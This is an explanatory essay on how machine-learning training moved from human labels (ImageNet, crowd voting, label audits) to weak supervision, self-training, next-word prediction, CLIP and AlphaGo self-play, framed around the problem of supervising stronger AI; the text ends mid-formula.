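# Removing Human Labels from Machine Learning, from ImageNet to Model-Written Feedback, and What It Means for Supervising Stronger AI

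## Background on learning from human labels, with ImageNet as the example (2005–2015)

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. In supervised learning, for many years its most common form, each example has a label, which is the answer, category or judgment the program should learn to reproduce. A photograph might come with the word "strawberry", or a recording with its transcript. People had to supply these labels, and until about 2013 progress in fields such as image recognition depended heavily on how many labels researchers could collect. Since then, other training signals have replaced much of this labeling, including raw text and images, the rules of games, models of human preferences, language models that act as judges, and programs that check answers and proofs. The shift made training cheaper, but it also raised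 the question of how people overseeing these programs can tell good output from bad when they no longer label the examples and, in some fields, could no longer label them correctly.

ImageNet is the standard example of the older approach of learning from human labels. It contains about 14 million photographs, which tens of thousands of paid workers sorted into categories. In 2012, a neural network trained on part of it changed the direction of the field.

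### One photograph and its label

A computer stores a digital photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier is a function that takes in this grid and outputs a probability for each category on a fixed list. The probabilities depend on the classifier's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. A classifier can have many millions of parameters.

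Given a photograph labelled "Burmese cat", an untrained classifier with 1,000 categories assigns each category a probability of roughly 0.001, including the correct one. The training program compares this prediction with the label and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the labelled category, so a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives zero. The program then uses calculus to find, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step that way. After this step, called an update, the classifier would put slightly more probability on "Burmese cat" for the same picture. AlexNet, the 2012 network, used a batch of 128 images for each update and went through all 1,281,167 training images about 90 times,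 making about 900,000 updates.

This arithmetic pushes the parameters toward whatever label the picture was given, whether or not that label is correct. If the label had been "Siamese cat", the same steps would have pushed the parameters toward that answer just as strongly.

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it can classify new ones. Researchers therefore keep some images out of training, called the test set, and count how often the classifier labels them correctly. Ideally they would compare its answers with the correct ones, called the ground truth, but in practice they compare them with labels that usually came from the same people and procedure as the training labels.

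### Learning from a score instead of an answer

Supervised learning needs someone who knows the right answer beforehand, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's answer. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing an output in a given situation. The policy produces an output and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

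For example, a program learning draughts gets a reward of 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one, without being told which moves were mistakes. Over many thousands of games, training raises the probability of the moves that appear more often in wins. If the policy picks output y with probability p(y), and y receives reward r(y), training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all outputs. If there are two equally likely answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, the expected reward is 0.5. It rises to 0.9 when the policy picks the good answer nine times in ten.

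A label gives the right answer, whereas a reward only scores the answer a model produced. A reward therefore carries less information per example, and the model has to produce a good output by chance before it can learn from it. But a model trained on rewards isn't limited to answers that people wrote down, so it can become better than anyone who demonstrated the task. If the reward contains errors, the model can also become very good at exploiting them.

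### How ImageNet's makers collected their labels

The image datasets of the early 2000s were small. The PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2005 and set the pattern for later ones, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in its 2010 edition. In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues planned a much larger dataset that would cover most of about 80,000 concepts with 500 to 1,000 clean images each.

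ImageNet took its concepts from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. Using a dictionary settled which sense of each word was meant before labeling began. In an earlier online game, two players typed words for the same picture until they matched, but a word like "bank" could mean a riverbank or a business, and the players mostly typed general words.

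To collect candidate images, the team searched for each concept's synonyms on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added queries that included words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the team had over 10,000 candidates per concept on average, but only about one in ten search results showed the right concept.

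Sorting the candidate images was the hard part, and Li Fei-Fei and Deng described three attempts at it in their talk *Where have we been?* (2017). They first thought of using undergraduates. Checking 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 concepts three times, at two images a second, would take one person 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. Next they considered letting algorithms do part of the sorting, but objected that machine-generated datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time". Anyone who has since replaced human labels with a model's output has had to overcome this objection.

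The approach that worked used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people did small tasks for small payments. From July 2008 to April 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries went through more than 160 million candidate images. The finished collection holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, so roughly 9 percent of the candidates were kept, which is consistent with the search engines' hit rate.

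Each worker saw the definition of one concept, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and marked the images that contained the object without having to name it. Because workers make mistakes and some ignore the instructions, several people judged each image independently. The number of votes needed depended on the concept. For each concept, at least ten workers first voted on a random sample of images, and Deng and colleagues used those votes to compute the probability that an image showed the concept, given each pattern of answers. After one yes vote, the probability was 85 percent for "cat" but only 69 percent for "Burmese cat". After three yes votes out of three, it was 99 percent and 90 percent. The system then kept collecting votes on each remaining image until the confidence passed a preset threshold.

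### What a majority vote can and cannot correct

Suppose three annotators each get a yes-or-no question right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three can be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. With five such annotators the probability rises to 0.942, and with enough of them the majority is almost never wrong.

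All of this depends on the errors being independent. If the three annotators mislabel the same pictures, their majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as each annotator alone, so paying for the second and third labels gains nothing. Real cases fall somewhere between. Suppose every annotator mislabels the same tenth of the pictures and errs independently on the rest, with each still right 80 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 86.9 percent of the time, and adding more votes can't raise that above 90 percent.

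The horned viper of the Sahara and the sidewinder of North America look nearly identical to non-specialists. One ImageNet photograph was labeled a horned viper until Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, traced it by reverse image search to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes from untrained workers would hardly have helped. Volkov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for fine-grained categories.

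### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

From 2010 to 2017, ImageNet's makers and their collaborators ran a yearly contest on a subset of the collection. From 2012 on, it used 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Each image had only one label, but many showed several objects, so the usual score allowed an entry five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

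The winners of 2010 and 2011 computed hand-designed descriptions of each picture's local patterns and fed them to a fairly simple classifier. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional neural network. This kind of network passes an image through successive layers of small sliding filters and learns those filters during training. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. Its top-5 error was 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent when the team also used ImageNet pictures from outside the contest's set. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using the older kind of method, had an error of 26.2 percent.

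Networks of this general design had existed since the late 1980s, but by 2012 the hardware was far faster and there were far more labelled pictures to learn from (Caltech 101, a well-known dataset from 2003, had about 9,000). The rest of the field switched almost at once, and in 2013 the vast majority of entries were convolutional networks. The winning errors below come from Russakovsky and colleagues for the years through 2014, and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for the years after.

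| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

### How people scored on the same task

By 2014 the networks were good enough to make a comparison with people interesting. Andrej Karpathy wrote an interface that showed one image next to the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and let a person pick five. Untrained people do badly at this task because they never consider categories they do not know exist, so Russakovsky and colleagues relied on two annotators who practised first.

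One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute, though dog breeds and similar categories took several minutes each. This annotator had a top-5 error of 5.1 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0 percent. About 37 percent of the better annotator's errors were confusions among similar dogs, monkeys, snakes or birds, and another 24 percent came from overlooking a category. GoogLeNet had few problems with dog breeds but failed more often on small or thin objects and on colour-filtered photographs.

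An error rate of 5.1 percent became known as human-level performance. In early 2015 Microsoft announced that researchers in its Beijing laboratory had reached 4.94 percent, and called this the first result to surpass people on the task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet as the first, but ResNet came from Microsoft later that year, when the 4.94 percent result was already below the human figure.

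The margin was thin. The human error rate of 5.1 percent, measured on 1,500 images, has a standard error of nearly 0.6 percentage points, several times the gap. ResNet's 3.57 percent is lower by more than twice that standard error. But the human figure comes from one person, and at least one of the two annotators was right on all but 2.4 percent of the 204 images they both labelled, so two practised people together could recognise more than the single score suggests. The networks had outperformed only one well-prepared person at picking from 1,000 names, as judged by labels that other people had made by answering an easier question.

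### What later audits found wrong with the labels

ImageNet's makers, Russakovsky and colleagues, checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7 percent. Later audits found many more errors, in large part because their annotators answered a different question.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) stressed that the original workers had only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, rather than choosing among alternatives. A worker who was asked whether a picture showed a quill might accept a feather boa, an example from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), which also reported a school bus labeled "passenger car". Other faults had nothing to do with careless workers. Many pictures show several equally prominent objects but carry only one label, whichever word the team had searched for.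 A few pairs of categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", have no visible difference.

To get better labels, Beyer and colleagues had six neural networks propose candidates for the 50,000 validation images. The researchers kept the original label where all six networks agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five raters judged the candidates side by side. Measured against the new labels, the original labels were right 90.02 percent of the time, while two networks, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored 90.55 and 90.54 percent. By this measure, the best image classifiers of 2020 agreed with careful raters slightly more often than ImageNet's own labels did. The difference of half a percentage point is weak evidence, though, because BiT-L had also learned from outside data and was one of the six networks that proposed candidates.

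When labelling errors are scattered, the wrong labels on similar pictures differ from one another while the right ones agree, so training tends to settle on the right label. This does not happen when the errors are systematic. A picture of a desktop computer, for example, usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are valid ImageNet categories. Someone who chose at random among the valid labels would match the original label, "desktop computer", about 30 percent of the time. The Noisy Student model matched it 71 percent of the time, because it had learned patterns in how the labels were assigned as well as what computers look like.

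In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 ImageNet validation images whose labels conflicted with a trained network's confident predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each image. For 2,916 images, nearly 6 percent of the validation set, fewer than three of the five workers upheld the label. For 1,428 of these, a majority agreed on a different label. For the rest, both labels applied, neither did, or the workers could not agree. The 6 percent is a lower bound, since nobody reviewed the images the algorithm did not flag. Across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, the label error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent.

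Northcutt and colleagues found that the labelling mistakes were mostly systematic. On the mislabelled images, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and gave the corrected answer less often. Their greater capacity had made them better at predicting the labeller's answer, including when it was wrong.

In the most recent and most pessimistic audit, Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators recheck the validation set with model suggestions on the screen. They estimated that about 12 percent of the labels are wrong. A third of the images need more than one label, and 3.8 percent show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The team had expected to write its guidelines once, but had to keep revising them to cover new cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. On a set of hard images where a language model had contradicted the annotators, they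 accepted its answer about half the time.

The estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet rose from 0.3 percent in 2014 to 12 percent in 2026 because each audit defined an error differently and the later ones gave annotators more alternatives to consider. A third of the images need several labels, so they never had the single correct label that the contest assumed.

### What labels cost, and what they cannot contain

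The human time needed for labelling grows with the number of examples and the difficulty of the question. At the practised annotator's pace of one image a minute, labelling the contest's training set alone would take one person more than ten working years. More detailed labels take even longer. Li Fei-Fei and Deng calculated that recording which of 200 kinds of object appear in each of 400,000 images takes 80 million yes-or-no answers. The organisers made the job feasible only by asking about broad groups first, so that they asked about mammals only if an image contained an animal, and about cats only if it contained a mammal. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that with billions of images it would "become impossible to obtain even one clean label for every image", and that algorithms would have to rely on weaker forms of supervision.

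The other limit, which more money does not remove, is the labellers' knowledge. Repeated votes remove scattered mistakes, and so to some extent does training itself, but neither adds knowledge that no labeller had. If nobody in the pool can tell a sidewinder from a horned viper, their votes will not distinguish the two snakes and will give a network no signal for telling them apart.

Experts, such as herpetologists for the reptile photos, could in principle have corrected the mistakes of ImageNet's labelers. When an AI system outperforms every available person at a task, there is no better-informed person to ask. A grader may be unable to tell a correct 200-page proof from one with a gap on page 140, and a model that learns from that grader's verdicts learns to write proofs that look right to the grader. Scalable oversight is research on methods for supervising AI systems on work that the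 supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. The supervisor may be a person helped by tools or other models, or a model that judges in the person's place.

ImageNet made labeling easier by asking people to confirm a proposed name, which is much easier than finding the right one among 1,000. But because they never saw the alternatives, they could accept a wrong name, as when a feather boa was labeled a quill.

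## Training signals taken from the data itself (2013–2021)

Between 2013 and 2021, researchers found several ways to train on examples that nobody had labelled one by one. Some methods started with human rules or a modest set of human labels and applied them to far more data. Others, called self-supervised learning, took the training target from the data itself, such as the next word of a text. By 2021, a model that had used none of ImageNet's training labels could classify the dataset's photographs about as well as a standard network from 2015.

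### Rules that vote on the label

Suppose a drug-safety team wants a program to find sentences reporting that a chemical causes a disease. An expert could read and mark thousands of sentences. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) instead had experts write short programs called labelling functions. One of their examples looks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease. It outputs "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease does, and it abstains if the word is missing. Another looks up the pair in a toxicology database. Training on labels like these, which are easy to produce but error-prone, is called weak supervision.

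The functions often disagree, so Snorkel has to estimate how far to trust each one. The obvious way would be to compare their votes with the ground truth, but that is exactly what the team lacks. The rates at which the functions agree with one another turn out to be enough. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a version simple enough to work by hand. Write the true answer and each vote as +1 or −1, and let a be the average of vote × truth for one function. A function that is right with probability p has a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect function and 0 for a coin flip. If functions 1 and 2 make independent errors, the average product of their votes, m₁₂, equals a₁ × a₂, because the truth multiplied by itself is always 1 and drops out. Three functions give three such products and three unknowns, and solving for the first gives

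a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Suppose functions 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of the sentences, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The average products are then 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, and 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. This gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so function 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the other two. Three functions that were right only 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree just as often, so the method must also assume that the functions are better than chance on average.

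Snorkel itself used a slower statistical procedure on the same kind of evidence. It then combined the votes into a probability for each sentence and trained a neural network on these probabilities.

As with ImageNet's voters, the result depends on how independent the errors are, but here dependence can do more damage. Ratner and colleagues describe ten functions, five of which always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99 percent of the time. Because the first five always agree, a procedure that assumes independence rates them 100 percent accurate and the other five 50 percent accurate. Snorkel therefore searches the votes for functions that duplicate one another and corrects for them. It can't detect an error that all the functions share, because their agreement looks the same as accuracy.

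The networks learned to recognize cases that the rules missed. One sentence in the chemical-disease data reads "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." None of the 33 labelling functions gave it a label, but the trained network correctly marked it as a case of a chemical causing a disease. The network's F1 score on that task was 45.3, compared with 47.3 for one trained on hand labels. (F1 combines the share of a program's findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) On a second task, finding married couples in news articles, both kinds of network scored 54.2.

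Ratner and colleagues also taught biomedical researchers to use Snorkel in a one-day session. Models built from the researchers' functions averaged 30.4 on the married-couples task, against 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of crowd labels. That is a weak baseline, because seven hours at ten seconds a label yields only about 2,500 labels, and training on the full crowd-labelled set gave 54.2. People still had to label a test set and a small development set for checking the functions while writing them.

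### A model's own guesses as labels

A rule that recognises a Burmese cat from pixels is hard to write, so a more practical source of cheap labels for images is a classifier already trained on a smaller labelled set. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) ran a network on unlabelled images, took the class with the highest predicted probability for each one, and trained the network on that class, called a pseudo-label, as if it were the true label.

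ImageNet's makers had rejected machine labelling on the ground that it could only match the best existing algorithms, and a network that trains on its own guesses does seem likely to become surer of them without becoming more accurate. The best-known counterexample is Noisy Student, which Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) described in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. The procedure has four steps:

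1. Train a network, the teacher, on ImageNet's labelled photographs.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled photographs and record its probabilities for each class. Xie and colleagues started with about 300 million images from JFT, a collection at Google, and ignored the labels it came with. They dropped images on which a small classifier had low confidence and capped the number per class, which left 81 million different images.
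3. Train a second network, the student, on both sets. The student is at least as large as the teacher, and it trains under noise: the program distorts its images and switches off random parts of the network.
4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

The largest network in the study had a top-1 accuracy of 85.5 percent when it trained on ImageNet's labels alone. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, so it is stricter than the contest's five-guess score. Three rounds of the procedure raised accuracy to 87.6, 88.1 and then 88.4 percent. The previous record, 86.4 percent, had required 3.5 billion Instagram images with hashtags. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, accuracy rose much more, from 49.6 to 83.7 percent.

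### When a student beats its teacher, and when it copies the mistakes

Training on a teacher's guesses strengthens the teacher's majority answer within a group of similar examples. If the teacher labels eight of ten similar photographs of Burmese cats correctly and two as Siamese, a student that has to give nearly the same answer to similar pictures can't reproduce all ten labels. Its loss is lowest when it gives "Burmese" a probability of 0.8 for every picture, which makes its top guess right on all ten. But if the teacher had labelled only three correctly and seven as Siamese, the same averaging would have made the student wrong on all ten.

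*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) turns this intuition into a theorem. The student will be accurate on the true labels if it fits the pseudo-labels well and its answers don't change when the input changes slightly. Any sufficiently large set of examples must also have enough close neighbours with the same true label, so that correct labels can spread to the examples the teacher got wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends the analysis to teachers that abstain on some examples, as Snorkel's functions do. It accounts separately for the student correcting wrong pseudo-labels and giving right answers where there was no label, as with the magnesium sentence. Weak-to-strong generalization is the broader case in which a strong model outperforms the weaker one that labelled its training data.

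Noise pushes the student to treat similar pictures alike, because the student must give a distorted image the same label that the teacher gave the clean one. Xie and colleagues tested this with a teacher at 83.3 percent accuracy, a student of the same size, and 1.3 million unlabelled images. The student reached 83.9 percent with noise and 83.2 percent without it, slightly below the teacher. Without noise, a student that can fit each of the teacher's guesses separately gets the lowest possible loss by copying the teacher exactly, so training does not push it to average them. With 130 million unlabelled images and a baseline of 84.0 percent, the student reached 84.3 percent without the added noise and 85.1 percent with it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the randomness of ordinary training accounts for the gain without added noise.

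A pseudo-label can record only the teacher's top class or the probability the teacher gives each class. If the teacher is 51 percent sure of one class and 49 percent sure of another, recording only the top class treats it as certain. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) argues that this makes errors accumulate faster and recommends using the probabilities instead, as Noisy Student did in its main experiments.

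None of this helps with a mistake that the teacher makes consistently across a group of images, so Noisy Student kept ImageNet's bias toward "desktop computer" over equally valid labels.

### Predicting hidden words

Pseudo-labels require a teacher model, which itself needs human labels. A model can train on text without either by predicting hidden words, because the original text supplies the answers.

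Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used this idea in a program that became known as word2vec. In one version, a very simple network receives a word and predicts the words within ten places on either side. It represents each word as a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The predictions were only a means of producing these vectors, which other programs could use as a starting point. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result closest to "queen". Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day. To test the vectors, however, the researchers had to compile lists of word pairs by hand, such as Athens and Greece, from which they built 19,544 questions.

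A word2vec vector is the same wherever the word appears, so "bank" gets one vector for rivers and money alike. Later networks processed whole passages. In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, introduced GPT, which trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books to predict each word from the words before it. (Strictly, these models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The loss is the one used for ImageNet, summed over every position in the text, with the whole vocabulary as the list of categories:

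loss = −Σ ln P(next word | preceding words)

When training on the text "The Tiber flows through Rome", a model might give "through" a probability of 0.5 after "The Tiber flows", for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. For the next word, it might give "Italy" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.2. The actual word is "Rome", so the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The two losses add up to 2.30, which is −ln 0.1, where 0.1 is the probability the model gave to "through Rome" after the first three words. The update then raises the probability of "Rome" in this position and lowers that of "Italy", although "Italy" would also have been true. Over billions of words, a model can lower such losses most easily by learning grammar, style and many facts, such as the locations of rivers.

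GPT still needed labels at the end. Its makers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a labelled set for each task, and it then had the best results to date on 9 of 12 tasks. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) followed the same plan but predicted hidden words from the text on both sides. The program selected 15 percent of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, masked most of them, and trained the network to restore the originals. At the same size as GPT, BERT did better mainly where labels were scarce. On two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 66.4 against GPT's 56.0 on the one with 2,500 labelled examples, and 84.6 against 82.1 on the one with 392,000. Pretraining on raw text had reduced the number of labels needed for a useful classifier, in some cases to a few thousand.

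### Why next-word prediction gives abilities but does not select among them

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) left out fine-tuning altogether in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2. They reasoned that the web is full of written examples of people doing tasks. For instance, a page may quote a French sentence and then give the English, and a model can predict the English words well only by translating. In principle, a model that predicted all text perfectly would need no separate training on translation, because translations are part of that text.

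In practice, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, partly succeeded. On a test of answering questions about a passage, its F1 score was 55, compared with 89 for people. It matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. It translated French into English badly, but better than several systems built to learn translation without paired texts, even though its 40 gigabytes of training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French.

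A model that only translates learns the probability of an output given an input, and its dataset determines the task. A general model's output must also depend on the task, but next-word training doesn't specify it. A web page may follow a news article with readers' comments, a related story, an advertisement or a summary. The model learns all of these continuations from its training text and divides its probability among them. The user can shift that probability only by adding text that makes one continuation more likely.

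Radford and colleagues measured the effect on summaries by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each article. This is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which people often write before a summary. GPT-2's output scored 21.4 for word overlap with human summaries, compared with 15.0 without the hint, so the model had some ability to summarise that it mostly didn't use without the hint. The ability was slight, since three random sentences from the article scored 21.0.

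The loss also does not distinguish good text from bad. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, GPT-2 gave Charles Darwin a probability of 83 percent, but when asked for the largest US state by land area, it wrongly answered California, with a probability of 59 percent. A wrong answer on a web page affects the model just as a wrong label on a photograph does. If a model could continue a text as either an expert or a confused forum user, this training alone would do nothing to favor the expert.

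### Matching pictures with captions

Images on the web often come with text that somebody wrote for another purpose. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the image and text belong together.

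Each update used a batch of 32,768 pairs. For every image, the program compared its vector with those of all 32,768 texts, converted the similarities into probabilities, and took the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that came with the image. It did the same for every text across all the images and averaged the two losses. The loss would be ln 32,768, or 10.4, for a model that gave every candidate equal probability, and 0.69 for one that gave the right partner a probability of 0.5. This is contrastive learning, in which a model learns by telling true pairs from false ones. The false pairs require no extra data because they are mismatched images and texts from the same batch.

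The team had first tried to predict captions word for word. That network learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than one that predicted which words occurred and ignored their order. A network trained to match captions to pictures learned four times faster still. The exact wording of a caption is hard to predict and has little to do with what the picture shows.

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a text for each category, such as "A photo of a Burmese cat", and picking the closest match. It reached 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, a 2015 network trained on all of them. But the best CLIP model was much larger and took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, so the result shows that captions can replace labels but doesn't show that they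 are a more efficient way to learn. CLIP's accuracy was also far below Noisy Student's 88.4 percent, and Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computing power to reach the best results across their tests.

Training a classifier on CLIP's vectors with ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on other collections of similar images. At least part of what the classifier learned from the labels was therefore specific to ImageNet.

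Captions can also contain knowledge that a crowd of paid labellers lacks. Five people who sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds without seeing examples were right 54 percent of the time on average. CLIP was right 93.5 percent of the time, probably because people who post pictures of their pets know the breed. CLIP did badly on tasks for which the web has few relevant captions. It did little better than chance at estimating the distance to the nearest car, and it scored 88 percent on handwritten digits, lower than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels.

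### What people still supplied

People had written all the text and captions and done much of the selecting. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three from other users' votes. In their 2019 paper, they thanked everyone who had written, shared and upvoted the material. CLIP's makers searched for image-text pairs using 500,000 queries, which included every entry in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet had taken its categories. So although CLIP was trained without ImageNet's labels, its makers had searched for images of the same concepts.

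The category names also needed work. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, so the word "crane" alone is ambiguous. Putting each name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5 points.

Researchers also still used hand labels to measure success. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that while developing CLIP they repeatedly checked it against labelled validation sets, often with thousands of examples each. By then, errors in the labels were limiting what such checks could show, since Noisy Student's score was already close to the share of ImageNet's labels that careful raters had judged correct.

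## Learning games without human moves (2016–2019)

GPT-2 and CLIP learned from text and captions that people had written. AlphaGo, the first strong Go program from the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, also learned from people at first, by imitating human moves in the board game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became much stronger than AlphaGo through self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself.

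In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games, far too many to search. Chess programs got around this problem by looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula that strong players helped to write, based on factors such as the remaining pieces and the king's safety. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found a similar formula that worked for Go.

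### AlphaGo's start from human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began with supervised learning much like AlexNet's. A convolutional network took in the board as a 19-by-19 image and predicted the move a strong human player had made. The labels came from 30 million positions in games on an online Go server, so nobody had to label positions specially. The network predicted the human move in 57.0 percent of positions outside its training set, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result from another group.

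The team then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy eventually won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Another network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position. When trained on human games, it mostly memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner. The team solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

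During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search through possible continuations. The network trained to imitate human moves was better at suggesting moves for the search than the stronger copy trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. In this version, self-play had not yet replaced human games as a source of move suggestions.

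AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game against Lee was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. If those commentators had been labelling moves for a training set, they would probably have marked this one as bad.

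### The self-play loop

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started again from a network with random parameters. For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. Training repeats four steps:

1. Search for a move. The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into the score of every move along the line.
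2. Play the game out. The program picks a move, favouring those that the simulations tried most often, and then searches on behalf of the other side. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. Train the network to predict, for each position, how often the search tried each move and who won the game.
4. Use the improved network to guide the next round of searches.

At each point in a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

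Q + c × P × √(N₁ + N₂ + …) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant. The sum under the root counts the simulations that have tried any move from that position. The second term is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as more simulations try the move.

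Suppose there are only two moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times, with an average evaluation of 0.1, and B 20 times, with an average of 0.3. With c set to 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.19 and B scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.44, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, the final count might be 400 simulations for A and 1,200 for B. A would then have 25% of the simulations and B 75%, compared with the network's original probabilities of 70% and 30%.

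The network trains on this revised preference with the loss

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

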